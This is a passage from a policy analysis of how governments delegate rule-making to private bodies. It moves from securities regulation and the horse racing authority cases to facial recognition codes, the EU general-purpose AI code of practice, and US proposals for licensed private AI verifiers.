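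Disapprovals are harder to count. A private body can revise or withdraw a proposal that runs into trouble, leaving no refusal on the record, so even a complete list of disapprovals would understate the SEC's influence. Between 2018 and March 2023, the SEC repeatedly refused to let exchanges list funds that hold bitcoin, disapproving more than 20 proposals. In August 2023 a court found one of the refusals arbitrary because the SEC had already allowed very similar funds based on bitcoin futures. The SEC approved the first funds that hold bitcoin in January 2024.

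Both defeats came from judges, not from the private bodies. A regulator must be able to give reasons that hold up in court when it amends or refuses a rule, but usually not when it suggests a change over the telephone. This makes informal pressure attractive to officials, though such pressure is harder for the public to follow.

### The horseshoe problem

In recent cases about horse racing, courts have examined how much power Congress may give a private rule-maker. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 lets a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. The Authority submits its rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which publishes them for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject them.

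Congress modelled the law on securities regulation but did not give the FTC the power to amend the Authority's rules. The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the Act. When people objected to the Authority's rule on which horseshoes horses may wear in races, the FTC said it could not question the Authority's choice.

In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was unconstitutional. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may exercise government power only if it is subordinate to an agency with authority over it. An agency that can't disagree with a private body's policy does not have that authority. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules.

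The same court accepted the amendment. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) explained that the problem had been the FTC's inability to second-guess the rules, not that a private body proposed them. Opponents argued that a bad rule could still apply until the FTC changed it. The court replied that the FTC could prevent this, for example by delaying when new rules take effect. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law have upheld this part of it, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

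The amendment changed the legality of the rules more than the rules themselves. On 3 January 2023, days after the amendment became law, the FTC ratified its earlier approvals in a single order. It could now reconsider the horseshoe rule on its merits, but the constitution did not require it to. The courts were satisfied because the FTC had this power, whether or not it had the staff or the inclination to use it.

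### An unsettled fight over enforcement

The Authority also investigates, issues subpoenas, conducts searches, imposes fines and goes to court. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the law gave it these powers without enough federal control. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling in October 2024, as Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* recounts. In June 2025 the Court told the appeals courts to reconsider their horse racing cases in light of *Consumers' Research*, a decision about a telephone subsidy fund. A private company calculates what telephone companies owe that fund. The Court allowed this because the company only makes recommendations and the federal agency keeps "decision-making power", as quoted in Horse Racing Nation's *Supreme Court returns HISA cases to lower courts for review*.

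The appeals courts reconsidered and still disagreed. On 17 December 2025 the Sixth Circuit again upheld the whole law. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reports the court's view that the Authority "lacks the final say" over both rules and enforcement, because the FTC can use its rule-making power to control how the Authority enforces the law. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again struck down the enforcement provisions. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but by then the Authority has already searched the stable and charged the trainer. The court also noted that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration or remove its directors, while the FTC has none of these powers over the Authority.

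The dispute is now before the Supreme Court. State of Oklahoma (2026), a petition that several states and racing organisations filed in May, challenges the power of the Authority, a private corporation, both to make rules and to enforce them. The federal government and the Authority had until 28 August to respond, according to the docket in the Supreme Court's *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). Gulf Coast Racing, one of the losing parties in the Fifth Circuit, has asked the Court to decide whether the Authority's directors are federal officers, whom the government must appoint. In September the Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks petitions, estimated a 28 per cent chance that the Court would hear that case, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical case.

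The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the merits of either petition. The Fifth Circuit has put its decision on hold, so the Act still applies in most of the country, though other litigation has blocked its enforcement in Louisiana and West Virginia.

### What a private AI rule-maker would need

A US law could let a private body draft binding AI rules, but under current case law it would need to give a federal agency real control over their content. The safest design would be to copy the amended racing law, since three appeals courts have approved it. A law that required the agency to accept any private standard that met broad statutory goals would be at serious risk of being struck down, because the Fifth Circuit struck down roughly that arrangement in 2022.

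A regulator probably doesn't need the power to amend private rules. The defect in the original horse racing law was that the FTC could neither change a rule nor refuse it on policy grounds. FERC can't edit a standard, but it can send one back if it thinks the standard protects the grid too little, and no standard binds power companies until FERC approves it. Courts have usually described the necessary power as one to approve, disapprove or modify rules, which suggests that a full veto would be enough. But no recent horse racing decision settles the point, so a cautious Congress would grant both a full veto and the power to amend.

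Letting private bodies enforce rules is legally riskier than letting them write rules. The US proposals for private AI verifiers would raise the question of whether private enforcement is lawful if a verifier could penalise a company or bar its product from sale on its own. Until the Supreme Court decides that question, legislators could avoid most of the legal risk by leaving searches, fines and lawsuits to a public agency, or by letting the agency take over a case at any stage.

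Voluntary standards raise fewer constitutional problems, because a company may ignore them and comply in another way. The European Commission must cite any standard that satisfies the law, which resembles the FTC's original position, but companies don't have to follow a harmonised AI standard. Congress could avoid much of the constitutional problem in an American version by making the standard one accepted way to comply with a public rule. The agency would then have to write that rule precisely enough to enforce it against companies that choose a different way.

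## AI rules drafted under weaker or stronger public powers

Governments can also have AI rules written outside the standards bodies. In 2014 the US Commerce Department invited companies and privacy groups to agree on rules for facial recognition, but it could not approve or replace the result. The EU appointed independent experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and could have imposed its own rules if the code had failed. American legislators have since proposed licensing private verifiers and letting AI companies choose among them. Companies' influence over the rules depends largely on what they lose by refusing.

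### Facial recognition talks that nobody could enforce

The talks on facial recognition grew out of a privacy framework that the White House published in February 2012. According to the law firm Hunton's *NTIA Releases Facial Recognition Technology Best Practices* (2016), the framework directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to oversee codes of conduct for particular business uses. The talks began in February 2014. Shops could use the technology to spot suspected shoplifters, for example, and social networks to name the people in a photograph.

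These talks were far more open than JTC 21's. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the official record, lists agendas, successive drafts (some with changes marked), and proposals from civil liberties groups, advertisers and the biometrics industry.

The main disagreement was over whether companies should have to get people's consent before using facial recognition to identify them, as privacy groups wanted. Hunton's *Consumer Groups Drop NTIA Multistakeholder Process* (2015) reports that nine groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), walked out on 16 June 2015, after 16 months. Their joint statement, EFF's *Privacy Advocates Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (2015), argued that people have a right to control who gets sensitive information about them. The groups said they could not even get agreement that people should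 be able to walk down a street without unknown companies identifying them by name.

Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University, complained in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that industry associations had taken a less protective position than the companies they represented. He pointed to companies that already turned on facial recognition only if customers chose it. An association has a reason to defend the member that would lose most from a rule, so talks between associations may produce a standard weaker than many companies' existing practice.

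Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, blamed the process itself, arguing that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might limit their business. Without an agreement, there would be no federal rule on consent, and Congress never passed the privacy bill that the White House wanted. NTIA could keep calling meetings, but a company that opposed a consent rule lost nothing by refusing to agree to one.

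The remaining participants, mostly from industry, agreed on a text in June 2016, 28 months after the talks began. It was three pages long, according to National Law Review's *NTIA Multistakeholder Group Reaches Consensus on Best Practices for Commercial Use* (2016). The text encourages companies to tell people about their use of facial recognition, protect the data and offer some control over sharing it with outsiders. It does not require companies to get consent before identifying someone. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* calls its contents "general guidelines" and lets companies decide how to apply them.

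The drafters left out detailed rules because they thought facial recognition had too many uses for such rules to be practical. Unlocking a phone does raise different problems from watching a shop entrance, but they could have written a consent rule that applied only to the shop. The text is weak mainly because it is vague, and a company that publicly adopted it would have few firm promises to break. Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) found "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals".

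Privacy groups might have secured a slightly better text by staying, but they had little bargaining power because the companies did not need an agreement. Leaving at least made it harder to present the result as a compromise with the public. Bedoya said that without the consumer groups, the process would be an "industry" one. A weak voluntary text can also be worse than none if legislators take it as a sign that they do not need to act.

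The law could require consent, and in Illinois it already did. A 2008 state law required companies to get written permission before collecting scans of people's faces, and let individuals sue. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under that law about naming people in photographs.

### A code written by appointed experts

The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair the working groups for the general-purpose AI code and let them decide the text, rather than asking companies to reach consensus. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), there were 13 of these experts, and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has long warned of its dangers.

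Work on the code began at the end of September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, collected comments on each, and delivered the final version on 10 July 2025. A company could object to a clause repeatedly, but it had no vote and could not stop the text from leaving committee.

The AI Act also gave the drafters a firm deadline, because the duties for general-purpose models would apply from 2 August 2025 with or without a code. If the code was not ready by then, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could adopt common rules for meeting those duties, so companies that wanted a say in the details had a reason to help finish the code. Even so, IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* notes that the experts missed their May target. They delivered the code only about three weeks before the duties began.

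The strictest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable models, those classed under the Act as posing "systemic" risks. Before releasing one, a company must prepare a report on how it assesses and reduces those risks, and keep the report up to date. It must also protect the model against theft throughout its life, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The company must test the model in ways others could reproduce, for instance by having people try to make it misbehave.

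### What happened to two safety provisions

The AI Office published the drafts, so outsiders can compare them, which they cannot do with drafts on JTC 21's closed platform. The provision on discrimination, for example, became weaker. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that signatories would recognise, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that companies might consider.

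The final code partly reversed this. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify the systemic risks their model poses. But the list of risks that every company must assess has only four entries: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company can therefore follow the procedure and conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

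A legal argument supported this change. The Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, but much simpler programs can also discriminate against job applicants. The drafts show that the clause became weaker, but not whether this argument or pressure from companies persuaded the chairs.

The provision on outside testing held up better. Both the third draft and the final code commit companies to using independent evaluators, with exceptions. Under the final text, a company may do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, although a company could qualify for it more easily by offering evaluators poor terms.

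The code leaves the most important threshold, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies. Each one sets its own levels, explains why they are appropriate, and decides whether its model stays within them. The AI Office can challenge that judgment. Independent experts with a strong public fallback thus produced more detailed duties than the facial recognition talks did, but they set no common limit on risk.

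### Approval, signatures and enforcement

The Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, 22 days after receiving the code. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the Commission found the code adequate under Article 56 of the AI Act, and that a board of member-state representatives made its own assessment. The opinion is not binding and does not have the legal effect of citation. In 2023, citation took the Commission more than a year on average.

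The Commission could act quickly because its own office had organised the drafting, but this also made its approval a less independent check. Rejecting the code the day before the duties began would also have left companies without guidance, and common rules would have taken months to write.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by early August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

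Meta's refusal shows how the arrangement differs from consensus. A company of that size might have delayed or weakened the text in a standards committee, but here it could only stay out, and the code went ahead for everyone else. Companies still had some collective influence. A code that nobody signed would have been embarrassing, so the chairs had to write something that most large developers would accept, even if they did not need the agreement of the least willing one.

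Companies that sign the code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow it, while other companies must show in some other way that they comply and may face more requests for information. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for new models since 2 August 2026, but it must wait until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Enforcement began too recently to tell whether signing makes much difference to how the Commission treats a company.

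### Private verifiers with a public licence

In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. For driverless cars, the government might set a maximum rate of injuries per million miles and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients exceeded it.

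This division of labour suits a field where officials struggle to hire engineers, but the government has to be able to measure the outcome, as it can with road injuries. It cannot wait to see whether a verifier has prevented an AI-assisted biological attack, and several years without a disaster may reflect luck. For rare dangers, officials must therefore judge the verifier's methods, which again takes expertise. The market that Bova and colleagues modelled has the same weakness, because its payments depend on the government discovering what private regulators missed.

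Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea to American legislators, describes its version in *Independent oversight marketplace for AI*. The government would set goals for safety and risk, and independent verification organisations would develop the technical criteria for meeting them. Companies could then seek certification from one of these organisations. The verifier would therefore both write detailed rules and check whether its clients follow them.

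### How California removed the main reward

Under the original March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). If a certified product injured someone, certification would be a defence against a claim for damages unless the misconduct was intentional.

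The defence even protected businesses that used the product carelessly. In one of the committee's examples, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified driverless cars but sends them onto the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

Public control over the certifiers was weak. The Attorney General had to designate at least one certifier, could not modify an applicant's plan, and would rely partly on the certifier's audit of its own independence. A designation lasted three years, but the Attorney General could revoke it earlier if, for example, the plan proved materially misleading, the certifier's methods became obsolete or a certified product caused significant harm. Fathom sponsored the bill and counted itself among the few organisations likely to qualify.

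After objections from consumer lawyers, civil society groups and industry, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. A later version, described in the California Legislature's *SB 813*, gave a new state commission the power to designate verifiers. The final law does not include that commission either.

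GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency. No company has to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

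That benefit is small. The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the original bill, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company followed reasonable safety practices, and the final wording comes close to their position. Victims keep their right to sue, but companies have much less reason to seek an audit, though customers or insurers may demand one.

### The danger of choosing the most lenient verifier

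The committee warned that verifiers competing for business might lower their standards. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $20 million to a company, and a strict verifier and a lenient one offer the same protection. If the strict verifier requires $12 million of extra safety work and the lenient one $2 million, the company gains $8 million with the first and $18 million with the second. If the protection is worth only $1 million, the company loses money with either. California's final law therefore reduces the temptation to shop for a lenient verifier largely by making any verifier less attractive.

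A legal duty to hire a verifier creates demand for verifiers without offering developers immunity. The federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would impose such a duty. It covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

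The company would still choose its own verifier, so the bill includes several safeguards:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for assessments and rules on conflicts of interest.
- The verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time.
- The government could order another assessment to check the findings.
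- The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the bill's safety level, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the company had ignored its advice.
- Congress's audit office would report every year on competition among verifiers and their independence from the industry.

The revocation rule gives verifiers a strong reason to look for problems and record them, but it may lead them to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves. Officials may also hesitate to use such a severe penalty if only two or three verifiers exist, because the revoked verifier's clients would immediately need another one.

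The bill has a similar problem. The duty to hire a verifier begins no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If every applicant is inadequate, rejecting them all would mean no verification, so officials may feel pressure to license the least bad one. Other duties, including annual compliance audits and incident reports, would still apply, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

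Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few small organisations could risk assessing a model whose failure might cost billions. But immunity also removes a reason to be careful, so the threat of revocation would be verifiers' main incentive to take care.

The FRONTIER Act does not define a fixed level of safety. It treats risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could cite future medical discoveries to justify a considerable danger, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, sees an advantage in keeping detailed technical standards out of the law, since methods will change. That is sensible for methods, but how much risk to accept is a political choice,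 and Congress would be passing it to private organisations.

SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result of an assessment, but it lets the company under assessment pay the verifier, so a lenient verifier can still expect repeat business. A stronger rule would have the government assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar change among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors were assigned at random, paid centrally and had their work rechecked. Auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI is harder to measure than factory pollution, and random assignment may not suit a market with very few qualified verifiers, but repeat checks would be practical even there.

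### Where the bills stood in late 2026

Several states have considered verification, though some of their laws do much less than first proposed. Virginia's bill started as a licensing scheme, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026), but the version that passed, Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, only orders a study of whether such a scheme would work. An Illinois law requires outside audits, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explains. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists both laws as enacted by August.

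| Measure | Main provision | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Public designation of verifiers, whom companies may hire | Signed on 9 September 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory third-party audits | Enacted by August 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary pilot | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 | Feasibility study | Enacted; report due on 1 November 2026 |
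| Ohio HB 628 | Voluntary verification | Introduced in the House |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Compulsory verification for the largest developers | In a House committee in September 2026 |

California enacted AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, on the same day as SB 813, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 had passed the state Assembly by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. That margin was probably easier to win once the immunity was removed.

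The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and names the Illinois law as a target. California's SB 813 might largely survive because it imposes no duty on developers. The federal bill leaves fines and emergency orders to public officials, which should reduce the constitutional risk that private enforcement created in horse racing.

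### Speed, strictness and legitimacy compared

| | Facial recognition talks | EU code | Licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 28 months to a final text | About nine months to a final text | California's criteria due 33 months after the first version of the bill |
| Strictness | Encouragement, with no consent rule | Detailed duties, but companies set their own risk limits | Depends on the verifier and any public minimum |
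| Legitimacy | Open drafts, but the privacy groups left | Open drafts and wide consultation, with appointed authors | Elected legislators set the goals, but clients choose and pay the verifier |
| Cost of refusing | None | The company must show compliance another way | None in California; daily fines under the federal bill |

The EU code was drafted fastest and was the more demanding of the two finished texts. Appointed authors probably helped, since no company could hold out for softer wording. The approaching legal duties must have helped too, but with only one case, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Openness alone clearly achieved little, because the facial recognition talks were at least as open as the drafting of the code.

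The code's legitimacy is more open to dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that model providers had special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer chances to influence them. Over a thousand people could comment on the code, but 13 unelected chairs decided what went into it. However, the chairs did not work for the companies they were regulating, and the public could read each draft.

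The comparison of speed makes the EU look faster than it was, because its experts began after legislators had spent more than three years agreeing on the AI Act. The facial recognition talks, by contrast, were meant to make up for a missing law, and the figure for California includes the time spent passing the bill. Strictness was easier to achieve in the code in one respect, because it applied to a few wealthy developers, several of which already had their own safety policies. The facial recognition text had to cover any business with a camera. Verification has no comparable record yet, because California has not yet set its criteria and the federal bill has not passed. Its strictness will depend on the verifiers, none of which has been licensed yet.
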